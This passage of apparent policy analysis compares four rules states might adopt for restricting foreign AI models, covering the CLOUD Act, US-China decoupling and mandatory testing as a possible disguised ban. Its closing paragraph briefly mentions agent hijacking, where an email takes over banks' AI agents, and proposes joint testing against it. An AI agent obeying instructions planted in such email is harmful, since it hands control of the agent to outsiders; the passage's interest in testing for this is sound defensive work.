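| Rule | What happens if every state adopts it |
|---|---|
| Ban any model whose developer a foreign government could compel | Most countries lose all the leading models, American ones included |
| Ban models from rival states | The United States and China lose each other's models, and other countries come under pressure to pick a side |
| Keep foreign models out of defence and a few other sensitive systems | Those systems use weaker models or none, and most other use continues |
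| Ban models that fail a published test | Trade continues, and governments argue about the tests |

The first rule would seriously harm American AI companies, which sell access worldwide and would fall under it because of the CLOUD Act.

The United States and China are already moving toward something close to the second rule. That rule would allow joint testing among allies and an incident channel between rivals, but developers would have little reason to meet the safety standards of a market they could never enter.

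Mandatory testing is the easiest rule to defend in principle, but a test can also be a disguised ban. China's security assessment for public chatbots already shuts out any model that discusses Tiananmen freely. The American equivalent would be a "trustworthiness" test that no Chinese company could pass. Tests for agent hijacking are a better place to start, because banks in Shanghai and Chicago are both harmed if a stranger's email can take over their AI agents. Even if they agreed on nothing else, officials in both countries could run the same attacks on the same weights and compare results.
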